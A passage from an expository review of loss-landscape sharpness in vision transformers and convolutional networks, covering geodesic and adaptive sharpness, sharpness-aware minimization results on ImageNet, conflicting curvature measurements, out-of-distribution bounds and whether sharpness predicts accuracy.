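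Geodesic sharpness, which da Silva and colleagues proposed, is meant to remove the whole family of symmetries. It treats all the weights that A connects as a single point, and considers only changes that lead away from that point. It then measures the size of a change relative to whole matrices instead of single weights. In one of their two versions, the squared size of a change (δ_Q, δ_K) is

Tr((W_QᵀW_Q)⁻¹ δ_QᵀδQ) + Tr((W_KᵀW_K)⁻¹ δ_KᵀδK)

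which has the same value for every choice of A. Finally, the change follows a geodesic, the equivalent of a straight line in this curved space. Geodesic sharpness is the largest rise in loss that one can reach this way within a distance ρ.

In the two-weight network, a geodesic multiplies a and b by the same growing factor. With ρ = 0.1, the loss rises by 0.0115 along the geodesic, compared with 0.0107 for adaptive sharpness, which uses straight lines. Each value is the same at (1, 1) as at (10, 0.1). With a suitable measure of distance, geodesic sharpness reduces to adaptive sharpness if we ignore the curvature of the path.

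Da Silva and colleagues know of no exact formula for the geodesics for attention, so they use a second-order approximation there and keep adaptive sharpness for the other layers. Their second way of measuring distance respects the symmetries equally well, so respecting them isn't enough to determine a single correct sharpness value.

They also note that these symmetries make half the weights redundant in an attention layer whose queries and values are as wide as its input. In ViT-B/16, only about 4% of the attention weights are redundant, because each of the 12 heads can mix only its own 64 numbers. But a few redundant directions may be enough to distort a measurement, since a single one caused the 50-fold difference in the two-weight example.

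### Comparing a ViT with a CNN

A ViT could have a λmax ten times that of a ResNet because its loss is more sensitive in a way that matters for new images. The difference may also come from the scale of the weights, which the two architectures' normalisation layers and training recipes affect differently. Andriushchenko and colleagues chose not to compare sharpness between architectures, or even between networks of different width or depth, because each has its own loss surface.

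Yao and colleagues removed batch normalisation from ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The 20-layer network reached a flatter minimum, but the 32- and 38-layer networks reached sharper ones. So even within one family of CNNs, the same design change can move sharpness in either direction. Standard ViTs use layer normalisation instead of batch normalisation, so comparing them with a ResNet also mixes the effect of normalisation with that of attention.

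The learning rate can also affect λmax directly. Andriushchenko and colleagues cite earlier work in which λmax settles at a value inversely proportional to the learning rate during gradient descent on the full training set. ViTs and CNNs are usually trained with different learning rates and optimisers, so their λmax values might differ for this reason alone.

Adaptive sharpness removes many of the scaling effects, but the same radius still isn't equivalent in two architectures. ViT-B/16 has about 3.5 times as many weights as ResNet-50, so a relative change of the same total length is spread over more weights and may not affect the two functions equally. Comparing two training methods for the same architecture, on the same images and with the same loss, avoids most of these problems.

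A high raw λmax can still help explain why a network is hard to train, even when it is a poor guide to how well the trained network will do on other images. Near a minimum, plain gradient descent is stable only if the learning rate is below 2/λmax. This limit is 1 at the point (1, 1) and about 0.02 at (10, 0.1).

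## Measured curvature of vision transformers and convolutional networks

The main evidence that ViTs reach sharper minima than CNNs comes from Chen, Hsieh and Gong's *When Vision Transformers Outperform ResNets without Pre-training or Strong Data Augmentations* (2021). They trained a ResNet-152, a ViT-B/16 and an MLP-Mixer on ImageNet-1K alone, with only random crops and horizontal flips as augmentation. An MLP-Mixer cuts the image into patches as a ViT does, but mixes information between them with a small fully connected network instead of attention.

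| Measure | ResNet-152 | ViT-B/16 | Mixer-B/16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | 60M | 87M | 59M |
| λmax | 179.8 | 738.8 | 1644.4 |
| Training loss | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| Training loss with noise added to the weights | 2.39 | 6.66 | 7.78 |
| ImageNet | 78.5% | 74.6% | 66.4% |
| ImageNet-C | 50.0% | 46.6% | 33.8% |

λmax was estimated by power iteration on a tenth of the training images. The ViT's λmax was about four times the ResNet's, and the Mixer's was about nine times the ResNet's. The average-case measure of curvature ranked the three networks in the same order. Gaussian noise in the weights raised the ResNet's loss by 1.5 and the ViT's by 6.0. A network that gives all 1,000 classes equal probability has a cross-entropy loss of 6.9, so the noise made the ViT's loss nearly as high as that of guessing.

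The ViT and the Mixer fitted the training images better than the ResNet did but were less accurate on new ones. This looks like ordinary overfitting, which Park and Kim did not find in ViTs trained with strong augmentation.

The three networks also had different training recipes. The ResNet trained for 90 epochs with SGD, and the other two for 300 epochs with AdamW and a different loss function. The gap in λmax therefore can't be attributed to the architecture alone, even without the rescaling problem.

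### Where the curvature is

Chen and colleagues also computed λmax for individual parts of the ViT, allowing the weights in only one part to change at a time. The patch layer at the start had the highest value, 300.4, although it holds less than 1% of the weights. The MLPs had a value of 281.4 and the attention layers 179.8. Among whole blocks, λmax fell from 44.4 in the first to 26.9 in the last.

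The Hessian of a plain MLP suggests why the early layers are sharper. Let M_k be the curvature of the loss with respect to the values in layer k before the activation function. Then

M_k = B_k W_{k+1}ᵀ M_{k+1} W_{k+1} B_k + D_k

Here W_{k+1} holds the next layer's weights, B_k holds the slopes of the activation function, and D_k comes from the activation function's curvature. Each step back through the network multiplies the curvature by a layer's weights twice, so the curvature can grow towards the input. A ViT also has attention and shortcut connections, so the formula describes it only roughly.

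Xiao and colleagues replaced the patch layer with a few small convolutions, which made ViTs much easier to train. High curvature in the patch layer could be one reason the replacement helped, since high curvature limits how large a stable training step can be. Attention is less likely to be the cause of the training difficulty, because the attention layers had lower curvature than the MLPs.

### The gaps in accuracy

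Much of the ViT's deficit on altered images follows from its lower ImageNet accuracy. ViT-B/16 was 3.9 points behind ResNet-152 on ImageNet, 5.0 on ImageNet-V2, 5.2 on ImageNet-R (renditions) and 3.4 on ImageNet-C (corruptions). The table also includes a pair of smaller models whose ImageNet accuracies were equal.

| Network | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
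| ResNet-152 | 78.5% | 66.3% | 25.3% | 50.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | 74.6% | 61.3% | 20.1% | 46.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.0% | 63.6% | 22.2% | 44.6% |
| ViT-S/8 | 76.0% | 64.2% | 19.2% | 47.1% |

One can estimate ViT-B/16's effective robustness from the ResNets with 50, 101 and 152 layers. Across these three networks, each extra point on ImageNet came with about 1.1 points on V2, 1.2 on ImageNet-R and 2.2 on ImageNet-C. Extending this trend down to the ViT's ImageNet accuracy of 74.6% predicts 62.1% on V2, 20.5% on ImageNet-R and 41.6% on ImageNet-C. The ViT scored 0.8 points below the trend on V2, 0.4 points below it on ImageNet-R and 5.0 points above it on ImageNet-C's corrupted images. The trend comes from only three networks, and some wider ResNets fell below it.

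In the matched pair, ViT-S/8 was slightly ahead of ResNet-50 on V2 and 2.5 points ahead on corruptions, but 3.0 points behind on renditions. Bhojanapalli and colleagues found the same pattern in their two matched pairs. If sharp minima harmed generalisation to shifted images in general, the ViT should have done worse on all three tests.

### Sharpness-aware minimization

Chen and colleagues then trained the same networks with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which Foret and colleagues had introduced. Ordinary training looks for weights w with a low training loss L(w). SAM looks for weights whose whole neighbourhood has a low loss:

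minimise over w: max L(w + ε), over all ε with ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ

Finding the worst ε exactly would take too long, so SAM approximates it with one gradient step. Each update has two parts:

1. Compute the gradient g of the loss at w and take a step of length ρ uphill, ε = ρg/‖g‖.
2. Compute the gradient again at w + ε, then go back to w and use this second gradient to update the weights.

SAM's second gradient roughly doubles the computation in each update. Training an ordinary ViT for twice as long did not improve its accuracy, so the extra computation doesn't explain SAM's gains.

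For a small ρ, the loss at the uphill point is about L(w) + ρ‖g‖, so SAM penalises large gradients as well as a high loss. The gradient grows faster away from the bottom of a narrow valley than a wide one, so the penalty favours wide valleys.

The rescaling problem also affects SAM. In the earlier two-weight network, a small error in the product ab gives a gradient about seven times as large near (10, 0.1) as near the equivalent point (1, 1), so SAM would favour (1, 1). SAM can therefore lower λmax partly by rebalancing weights, without changing what the network computes.

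### What SAM did to each network

SAM lowered λmax from 179.8 to 42.0 in ResNet-152, from 738.8 to 20.9 in ViT-B/16 and from 1644.4 to 22.5 in Mixer-B/16. After SAM, the ViT had a lower λmax than the ResNet. The table gives each network's accuracy with ordinary training, then with SAM. ResNet-152x2 is twice as wide as ResNet-152.

| Network | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
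| ResNet-50 | 76.0% → 76.7% | 63.6% → 64.6% | 22.2% → 23.3% | 44.6% → 46.5% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.5% → 79.3% | 66.3% → 67.3% | 25.3% → 25.7% | 50.0% → 52.2% |
| ResNet-152x2 | 79.3% → 81.1% | 67.3% → 69.6% | 25.3% → 28.1% | 50.8% → 55.0% |
| ViT-S/8 | 76.0% → 81.3% | 64.2% → 70.4% | 19.2% → 25.3% | 47.1% → 55.6% |
| ViT-B/16 | 74.6% → 79.9% | 61.3% → 67.5% | 20.1% → 26.4% | 46.6% → 56.5% |
| Mixer-B/16 | 66.4% → 77.4% | 50.8% → 63.9% | 14.5% → 24.7% | 33.8% → 48.8% |

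With SAM, ViT-B/16 went from trailing ResNet-152 on all four tests to leading on all four. Chen and colleagues point out that SAM improved accuracy more on corrupted images than on ordinary ones, but this is roughly what we would expect from the ResNets' trend. ViT-B/16 gained 5.3 points on ImageNet, which should bring gains of about 5.7 points on V2, 6.6 on ImageNet-R and 11.4 on ImageNet-C. The actual gains were 6.2, 6.3 and 9.9. SAM seems to have made the ViT a better classifier overall, with little change in its effective robustness.

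SAM also left ViT-S/8's weakness on renditions almost unchanged. Without SAM, ViT-S/8 scored 3.0 points lower on ImageNet-R than the ResNet-50 with the same ImageNet accuracy. With SAM, it scored 2.8 points lower than ResNet-152x2, although their ImageNet accuracies were within 0.2 points of each other. ViT-B/16 did not have this weakness after SAM. It scored 0.4 points higher on ImageNet-R than a ResNet-50 of twice the usual width, which had nearly the same ImageNet accuracy.

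Chen and colleagues tuned the strength of SAM, ρ, separately for each network, choosing 0.02 for ResNet-152, 0.2 for ViT-B/16 and 0.6 for Mixer-B/16. But even at ρ = 0.05, ViT-B/16 gained 2.9 points on ImageNet, more than any ResNet gained at its best ρ.

SAM also made the ViT's accuracy depend less on the choice of optimiser. When trained with SGD instead of Adam, the ViT reached 71.5% on ImageNet without SAM and 79.1% with it, less than one percentage point below Adam with SAM.

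### Hybrids, smaller training sets and transfer

Networks with more built-in convolution gained less from SAM. Chen and colleagues tested two hybrids in which a ResNet-50 processes the image and passes its feature maps to a transformer.

| Network | ImageNet, ordinary → SAM | ImageNet-C, ordinary → SAM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-S/16 | 74.4% → 78.1% | 46.5% → 53.0% |
| Small hybrid | 79.8% → 81.0% | 53.4% → 57.2% |
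| ViT-B/16 | 74.6% → 79.9% | 46.6% → 56.5% |
| Base hybrid | 79.7% → 82.4% | 54.4% → 61.0% |

Without SAM, the base hybrid was 5.1 points more accurate than ViT-B/16 on ImageNet, so adding convolutions improved accuracy about as much as SAM did. One explanation is that both make the loss smoother. But the hybrids' results include no curvature measurements, so this comparison can't show whether convolutions helped by smoothing the loss or by building in useful assumptions about images.

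SAM made up for only part of the ViT's need for data. With a tenth of the ImageNet images and ordinary training, ViT-B/16 reached 32.8% accuracy and ResNet-152 reached 54.6%. SAM raised these to 46.1% and 57.1%, halving the gap to 11 points. With half of the images, SAM almost closed the gap (75.4% against 75.6%). When the networks were pretrained on ImageNet-21K, SAM added only 1.4 points for the ViT and 0.3 for the ResNet. Results from lightly augmented training on ImageNet-1K therefore probably overstate how much SAM would help the ViT that Vishniakov and colleagues tested.

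Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned their ImageNet networks without SAM on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, flowers and pets. Using SAM during the earlier ImageNet training raised average accuracy on these datasets from 91.5% to 93.2% for ViT-B/16 and from 90.0% to 92.6% for ViT-S/16. ResNet-152 trained with SAM averaged 92.6%. The ViTs gained most on flowers, where accuracy rose by 3.3 points for ViT-B/16 and 5.1 points for ViT-S/16.

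This test included no ResNet trained without SAM, so it doesn't show whether SAM helps ViTs transfer more than it helps CNNs. ViT-B/16 with SAM beat ResNet-152 with SAM by 0.6 points, the same as its lead on ImageNet. Fine-tuning may also hide differences in the features, so these results have little bearing on ConvNeXt's linear-probe lead on VTAB.

### Does lower curvature cause the gains?

One reason to think there is a causal effect is that SAM, which aims to reduce sharpness, helped the networks with the highest λmax most. Another is that when Chen and colleagues removed the softmax from the ViT's attention, which left the attention weights unrestricted, λmax rose from 738.8 to 1236.2 and accuracy fell from 74.6% to 70.5%. But removing the softmax also makes the network more flexible, which could lead to overfitting regardless of the curvature.

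Other changes to ViT-B/16's training broke the link between λmax and accuracy.

| Training of ViT-B/16 | λmax | Training loss | Loss with noisy weights | ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary (weight decay 0.3) | 738.8 | 0.65 | 6.66 | 74.6% |
| SAM | 20.9 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 79.9% |
| Strong augmentation | 1659.3 | 0.85 | 1.23 | 79.6% |
| Weight decay 0.2 | 507.4 | 0.51 | 4.22 | 74.2% |
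| Weight decay 0.5 | 2251.7 | 0.98 | 7.21 | 74.4% |

Strong augmentation with Mixup and RandAugment raised accuracy almost as much as SAM did while more than doubling λmax. So a ViT doesn't need a low λmax to generalise much better. Average-case sharpness fits the accuracy gains better, since both methods made the network far less sensitive to random noise. The augmented run also had a lower learning rate and different regularisation settings, which may have affected its curvature.

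The weight decay results also cast doubt on λmax as a predictor of accuracy. Raising weight decay from 0.2 to 0.5 increased λmax more than fourfold, about as much as the difference between the ResNet and the ViT, yet accuracy changed by only 0.2 points. Much of the increase may come from the weights shrinking. The length of the weight vector fell from 339.8 to 211.8, and if a network's function doesn't depend on the scale of its weights, that shrinkage alone multiplies the curvature by about 2.6. Average-case sharpness also rose, again with almost no change in accuracy.

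Scale is a less convincing explanation for SAM's effect on the ViT. SAM lengthened the weight vector from 269.3 to 353.8, which would lower λmax by a factor of about 1.7 in such a network, but λmax actually fell by a factor of 35. Rebalancing between layers could account for more of the drop, but the total length of the weights doesn't show whether it occurred.

Besides changing the curvature and the weights, SAM greatly reduced the number of neurons active for any given image in the Mixer's first layers. An inactive neuron has a slope near zero in B_k, so this would reduce the curvature, but it also changes the features. SAM made a smaller difference in the ViT, whose neurons were already mostly inactive.

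SAM also made ViTs behave more as if they had trained with Mixup. Chen and colleagues blended pairs of training images equally and counted how often the network chose a class that belonged to neither image. This happened for 57.9% of blends after ordinary training, 39.6% with SAM and 21.4% with strong augmentation. The benefits of SAM and augmentation partly overlapped, since SAM alone added 5.3 percentage points to ImageNet accuracy and augmentation alone added 5.0, but together they added only 6.9.

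There is strong evidence that SAM helps lightly augmented ViTs, but comparisons between architectures are another reason to doubt that it does so by lowering λmax. SAM cut ResNet-152's λmax to less than a quarter but raised its ImageNet accuracy by only 0.8 points. Mixer-B/16 trained with SAM had a λmax of 22.5, far below the 179.8 of ResNet-152 trained without SAM, but was still 1.1 points less accurate.

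### Flatter but less convex

Park and Kim reached nearly the opposite conclusion about curvature. They measured smaller Hessian eigenvalues in a ViT than in a ResNet throughout training and concluded that self-attention flattens the loss. They saw a different problem in ViTs, which had many negative eigenvalues early in training, while the ResNet had only a few.

A negative eigenvalue means that the loss curves downwards in the corresponding direction, so it is not convex (bowl-shaped), which can make training harder. Park and Kim found fewer negative eigenvalues when they trained the ViT on more data, which may help explain why ViTs benefit from large datasets. Replacing the class token with the average of the patch vectors also reduced the negative eigenvalues and raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 2.7 points. Limiting attention to 5×5 patches had a similar effect on the eigenvalues.

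Some of their experiments changed the attention. More attention heads, or more dimensions per head, made the loss both flatter and more convex. Smaller patches made it flatter but less convex. These comparisons are better evidence about self-attention than the comparison with a ResNet, which differs from a ViT in many other ways. But they don't show that attention gives a flatter loss than convolution would in the same network.

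The two studies measured different things under different conditions:

| | ImageNet study (Chen, Hsieh and Gong) | CIFAR study (Park and Kim) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main networks | ResNet-152 and ViT-B/16 | ResNet-50 and a tiny ViT |
| Augmentation | Crops and flips | Strong, as for DeiT |
| Optimiser | SGD for the ResNet, AdamW for the ViT | AdamW for both |
| Images used for the Hessian | 10% of the training set | 10% of the training set, in batches of 16 |
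| Eigenvalues | The largest | The five largest in each batch |
| Stage of training | The end | From the end of the warm-up to the end |

Park and Kim measured the curvature of the loss that training had minimised, with augmented images and a weight decay penalty. They argue that using clean images and leaving out the penalty gives incorrect results. Andriushchenko and colleagues used clean images. The CIFAR study used batches of 16 images, which may also have inflated its top eigenvalues.

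The measurements don't directly contradict each other, but the general claims that self-attention always flattens the loss and that ViTs always reach sharp minima do. Neither claim holds in every case, since ViT-B/16 was sharper than ResNet-152 on ImageNet and the tiny ViT was flatter than ResNet-50.

Augmentation could explain part of the disagreement. With strong augmentation, ViT-B/16's loss under noisy weights was 1.23, below the 2.39 of the lightly augmented ResNet-152. Changing the training recipe can therefore make a ViT look flatter than a ResNet on average-case sharpness. Augmentation can't explain the disagreement about the top eigenvalues, because strong augmentation raised ViT-B/16's λmax. The optimiser, the dataset, the network size or the small batches must account for that part.

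### Ultrasound images and CIFAR-10

Later measurements also conflict. Hassan, Vakanski and Xian (2024), in *Do Sharpness-based Optimizers Improve Generalization in Medical Image Analysis?*, trained two CNNs and two transformers to tell benign from malignant tumours in 2,405 breast ultrasound images. They trained all four with the Adam optimiser until the networks classified every training image correctly.

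| Network | λmax, Adam | λmax, SAM | Trace, Adam | Accuracy, Adam | Accuracy, SAM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 10,631 | 384 | 18,203 | 80.2% | 84.0% |
| VGG-16 | 32.7 | 0.01 | 80.3 | 84.0% | 87.5% |
| ViT | 19.4 | 0.65 | 36.1 | 80.0% | 82.5% |
| Swin | 206.8 | 18.8 | 467.0 | 80.5% | 82.3% |

The ViT had the lowest λmax with Adam but also the lowest accuracy. The two CNNs' λmax values differed by a factor of about 325, and VGG-16's value fell between those of the two transformers, so whether a network was a CNN or a transformer didn't determine its curvature. The ViT's value is also uncertain. When Hassan and colleagues repeated the measurement with many small changes to the weights, the mean was 127.6 and the standard deviation was 390.5.

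SAM lowered λmax and raised accuracy in all four networks, but here the CNNs gained more than the transformers. The test set had only about 481 images, so the ViT's gain of 2.5 points means it classified about 12 more images correctly. The difference between the CNNs' and the transformers' gains could easily be due to chance.

Flatter networks weren't always more accurate in these experiments. A variant called CR-SAM, which penalises the trace of the Hessian, cut the ViT's λmax to 0.79, but its accuracy fell slightly to 79.0%. In VGG-16, the same method raised λmax to 3,935 and accuracy to 86.3%. Adaptive SAM, which scales the uphill step to the size of each weight, helped both CNNs but lowered Swin's accuracy to 60.7%. The Swin run probably failed, since always answering "malignant" would score about 63%.

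The ViT was again the sharper network on CIFAR-10. In *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) trained ResNet-18, VGG-19 and a ViT with the same batch size and learning rate, using ten seeds each. They measured sharpness partly with the Fisher–Rao norm, which is based on how the loss changes when all the weights are scaled together. Unlike λmax, it is meant to avoid the rescaling problem.

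Without regularisation, the ViT had a Fisher–Rao norm of 0.221 and a test accuracy of 61.0%, compared with 0.032 and 72.0% for ResNet-18. The ViT also scored higher on two other sharpness measures, by factors of about six and ten. These three measures are better evidence than raw λmax that the ViT was sharper. But both models were trained using SGD without augmentation, which works poorly for ViTs, so the results may reflect a poorly trained ViT.

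The training recipe again mattered more than the architecture. Crops and flips raised the Fisher–Rao norm more than a hundredfold in both models, to 22.8 for the ViT and 3.9 for ResNet-18, while accuracy rose to 72.4% and 88.6% respectively. Mason-Williams and colleagues suggest that ViTs may tend to learn narrower boundaries between classes, but say more work is needed to confirm this.

Across these four studies, the ViT was sharper than the ResNet when the ResNet had trained with SGD, and flatter when it had trained with Adam or AdamW. This doesn't show that the optimiser is responsible, because the studies differed in many other ways. For example, both of the Adam studies also used batches of 16 images. Researchers could easily test the optimiser's effect by training the same ResNet with each optimiser and measuring the sharpness of both versions in the same way.

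### SAM variants on a ViT and a CNN

In July 2026, Zhong, Milsom and Murray repeated the comparison on ImageNet-1K in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Muon*, using ViT-S/16 and ResNet-50 with three seeds per setting. They also tested Muon, an optimiser that treats a layer's weights as a matrix and evens out each update so that no single direction dominates. Their "spectral" version of SAM evens out the uphill step in the same way.

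| Uphill step | Optimiser | ViT-S/16, ImageNet | ViT-S/16, ImageNet-R | ResNet-50, ImageNet | ResNet-50, ImageNet-R |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | AdamW (ViT) or SGD (ResNet) | 74.26% | 32.68% | 77.35% | 36.04% |
| None | Muon | 74.95% | 34.35% | 77.05% | 34.92% |
| Standard SAM | AdamW or SGD | 79.17% | 39.17% | 77.99% | 37.50% |
| Standard SAM | Muon | 79.97% | 41.68% | 77.84% | 37.92% |
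| Spectral SAM | AdamW or SGD | 78.71% | 38.13% | 77.77% | 36.75% |
| Spectral SAM | Muon | 80.23% | 42.18% | 78.55% | 38.12% |

The ImageNet-R scores are much higher than those Chen and colleagues reported, probably because the networks had to choose among only the 200 classes in that test, but the pattern is the same. Without SAM, the ViT was 3.1 points behind the ResNet on ImageNet and 3.4 behind on ImageNet-R. With standard SAM and the usual optimisers, the ViT was 1.2 points ahead on ImageNet and 1.7 ahead on ImageNet-R.

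The ordinary ViT fitted the training images almost as well as the ResNet, with a training accuracy of 92.4% compared with 93.3%. SAM lowered the ViT's training accuracy to 91.0% but raised its accuracy on new images by 4.9 points, so it mainly reduced overfitting. Zhong and colleagues measured sharpness only in a small ViT trained on CIFAR-100, so the ImageNet results don't show whether the flattest network was also the most accurate.

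The ViT trained with spectral SAM and AdamW and the ResNet trained with spectral SAM and Muon had nearly the same ImageNet accuracy, at 78.71% and 78.55%. They also scored nearly the same on ImageNet-R, at 38.13% and 38.12%. This test of renditions was the only one where ViTs had done worse than CNNs in the earlier matched pairs.

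## Whether sharpness predicts accuracy on other datasets

SAM made ViT-B/16 flatter and more accurate, but that comparison involved only a few networks. Studies of dozens or hundreds of networks are a better test of whether sharpness predicts accuracy on new data. They address whether sharpness predicts which networks of one architecture are more accurate, whether it does so across architectures, and whether training methods that aim for flatness improve accuracy under a shift. These questions can have different answers. For example, sharpness could perfectly predict the accuracy ranking of ViTs and still be useless for comparing a ViT with a ResNet.

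### A bound on the loss under a shift

In *Towards Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization Bounds via Sharpness*, Zou, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024) proved an upper limit on a network's loss on shifted data. The limit is lower for flatter networks.

Their argument starts by dividing all possible inputs into K cells. Within a cell, the loss on any input differs from the loss on a training example by at most ε. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss on the shifted data is then at most

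training loss + M·d + 2ε + 3M √((2K ln 2 + 2 ln(2/δ)) / n)

Here M is the largest possible loss and n is the number of training examples. The distance d measures how differently the training data and the shifted data are spread over the cells, by adding up the differences between their shares in each cell. If a shift only moves images within their cells, d is zero.

Zou and colleagues connected sharpness to ε by showing that ε has an upper limit that grows with ‖w‖² · trace(H), the squared length of the weights multiplied by the trace of the Hessian. This product is a version of relative flatness, a measure that, despite its name, is higher at sharper minima. They proved the result for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, where the first layer's weights are random and fixed and training changes only the output weights. They also derived similar results for two simple linear models,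 but ResNets and ViTs are very different from all of these models.

The bound can also be too loose to be useful. In one experiment, Zou and colleagues used 500 training examples and 1,000 cells, which makes the last term alone about 5M, where M is the largest possible loss. Any model would satisfy that bound. With the 1.3 million images of ImageNet-1K, the term falls below M only if there are fewer than about 100,000 cells, and sorting images by whether each of 17 chosen pixels is bright or dark would already take 131,072.

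If the shift is so large that half of the test images fall into cells with no training images, d is at least 1 and the limit again exceeds M, however flat the network is. This could easily happen when a network trained on photographs is tested on sketches or embroidery. Even a tight upper limit wouldn't guarantee that we rank networks correctly, since a sharper network can have a higher limit but a lower actual loss.

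Zou and colleagues found evidence of a link between sharpness and accuracy in small networks. They trained four-layer fully connected networks on handwritten digits rotated by various angles, leaving out one angle for testing. They used four training methods with six seeds each, and flatter networks tended to be more accurate on the unseen angle. However, they rescaled the sharpness values to make the four methods comparable before plotting them together, so the plot provides little evidence about whether a method that produces sharper networks generalises worse.

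### Training methods that aim for flat minima

In 2021, Cha and colleagues introduced Stochastic Weight Averaging Densely (SWAD), a method for domain generalisation, where a network trains on several kinds of data and then has to handle a kind it hasn't seen. SWAD averages the weights from many steps of one training run. Cha and colleagues argued that the averaged weights lie at a flatter minimum and therefore generalise better to the unseen data.

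SWAD's success is only indirect evidence that flatness helps, because averaging weights also cancels some of the noise in individual training steps. Cha and colleagues supported their explanation partly with plots of the loss surface, which show only two directions out of millions. Mason-Williams and colleagues found that such plots can look broader after regularisation even when sharpness measures designed to withstand rescaling have gone up.

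*Towards Understanding the Role of Sharpness-Aware Minimization Algorithms for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Schapiro and Zhao, 2024) compared ordinary training with eight versions of SAM, including the original. It used small CNNs for three image datasets and a fully connected network for tabular forest data. The table shows accuracy on the shifted data.

| Training | Digits rotated by 60° | Digits with shifted pixel values | Forest type, different distance from water | Portraits from later years |
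| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adam | 25.3% | 85.0% | 69.8% | 86.4% |
| Original SAM | 26.1% | 93.9% | 72.3% | 87.8% |
| SAM on normalisation layers only | 24.8% | 95.3% | 72.5% | 87.7% |
| Best of the eight versions | 27.2% | 96.5% | 73.6% | 90.8% |

The paper reports average relative improvements of 4.76% for the original SAM and 8.01% for the best versions, equal to 3.4 and 5.4 percentage points. About two thirds of the original SAM's gain comes from the digits with shifted pixel values. The 8.01% figure comes from picking the best version separately for each dataset, which favours SAM.

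Schapiro and Zhao also used different learning rates, 0.01 for SAM and 0.001 for plain Adam, so some of the difference may come from the learning rate. The version of SAM that perturbs only the normalisation layers did as well on average as the original, which suggests that SAM can help without searching for a rise in loss across all the weights.

Schapiro and Zhao then tested gradual adaptation, where a network labels and trains on a series of intermediate datasets before reaching the shifted one. SAM's average gain was only 0.82%. Their theoretical bound on error was asymptotically no better than an existing bound for training without SAM, so sharpness theory didn't explain even that small gain.

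These results make SAM worth trying when a network has to handle shifted data. They don't show that flatness causes the improvement, and the networks tested were much smaller than a ViT-B/16.

### Ranking ViTs trained on ImageNet

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested how well sharpness predicts generalisation in 56 ViT-B/16 models that Steiner and colleagues had trained from scratch on ImageNet-1K for 300 epochs and then fine-tuned on the same images. The models differed in their augmentation, weight decay, fine-tuning learning rate and use of dropout and stochastic depth (which skips random layers during training). Their ImageNet errors ranged from 21.8% to 37.2%, so there were large differences to predict.

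They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which compares every pair of models. It is 1 if the sharper model always has the higher error, −1 if it always has the lower error, and 0 if sharpness and error are unrelated. A τ of 0.44 means that the sharper model has the higher error in 72% of pairs.

The table also includes ViTs pretrained on ImageNet-21K and a set of fine-tuned CLIP models. All the measures are versions of adaptive sharpness, and those labelled "normalised" are corrected for the model's confidence. The values are for the middle of three perturbation sizes.

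| Models | Sharpness measure | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet-1K only | Worst-case, normalised | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.09 | −0.07 |
| ImageNet-1K only | Worst-case | −0.42 | −0.27 | −0.27 | −0.41 |
| ImageNet-1K only | Average-case, normalised | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| ImageNet-1K only | Average-case | −0.44 | −0.28 | −0.32 | −0.47 |
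| ImageNet-21K first | Worst-case, normalised | −0.48 | −0.46 | −0.33 | −0.51 |
| ImageNet-21K first | Worst-case | −0.10 | −0.01 | 0.11 | −0.07 |
| ImageNet-21K first | Average-case, normalised | −0.12 | −0.14 | −0.10 | −0.09 |
| ImageNet-21K first | Average-case | −0.07 | −0.08 | −0.08 | −0.11 |
| CLIP, fine-tuned | Worst-case, normalised | 0.04 | −0.39 | −0.28 | −0.41 |
| CLIP, fine-tuned | Worst-case | 0.20 | −0.51 | −0.18 | −0.58 |
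| CLIP, fine-tuned | Average-case, normalised | −0.21 | −0.02 | −0.27 | −0.06 |
| CLIP, fine-tuned | Average-case | 0.06 | −0.34 | −0.12 | −0.50 |

For the models trained on ImageNet-1K alone, most correlations between sharpness and error were close to zero or negative. Normalised worst-case sharpness distinguished models trained with dropout or stochastic depth from those trained without, but the two groups did not differ clearly in error. Within each group, models trained with higher weight decay had lower error on renditions, sketches and ImageNet-A fairly consistently, but their sharpness did not reflect this.

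Normalised average-case sharpness is the exception. For these 56 models, τ was between 0.29 and 0.46 on every test and at every perturbation size, so flatter models tended to have lower error. But τ was as high on ImageNet as on the shifted images. The measure may only identify better classifiers, without predicting which ones lose less accuracy under a shift than expected.

The exception also disappeared among the ViTs pretrained on ImageNet-21K, where the same measure had correlations between −0.06 and −0.25. Andriushchenko and colleagues then compared the two sets of models together. Those pretrained on ImageNet-21K generalised much better, although their normalised average-case sharpness was about the same or higher. Sharpness therefore can't explain why more pretraining data helped these ViTs.

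### How the learning rate can produce a correlation

The CLIP models are the clearest case of sharper networks doing better on shifted images. They were one CLIP ViT-B/32 and 71 versions of it that Wortsman and colleagues had fine-tuned on ImageNet with randomly chosen learning rate, training length, weight decay, label smoothing and augmentation. Worst-case sharpness had little relation to their ImageNet error, but sharper models usually had lower error on ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-A. Differences in ImageNet accuracy therefore don't explain the pattern.

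Andriushchenko and colleagues suggest that the learning rate does. It can affect sharpness and error separately:

1. A high learning rate tends to leave a network at a flatter minimum, because large steps are unstable in a narrow valley. For plain gradient descent, raising the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.1 lowers the largest stable λmax from 200 to 20.
2. A high learning rate during fine-tuning also moves the weights further from CLIP's original ones. This damages features that CLIP learned from a much larger and more varied collection than ImageNet.
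3. Those features help with sketches and renditions, so the flatter models do worse on them.

The correlation would then appear even if sharpness had no effect on accuracy. A network trained from scratch has no pretrained features to lose, and a high learning rate often improves its generalisation, so the same link between learning rate and sharpness would make flat minima look beneficial. Many older studies varied the learning rate or batch size, so this could explain some of their positive results.

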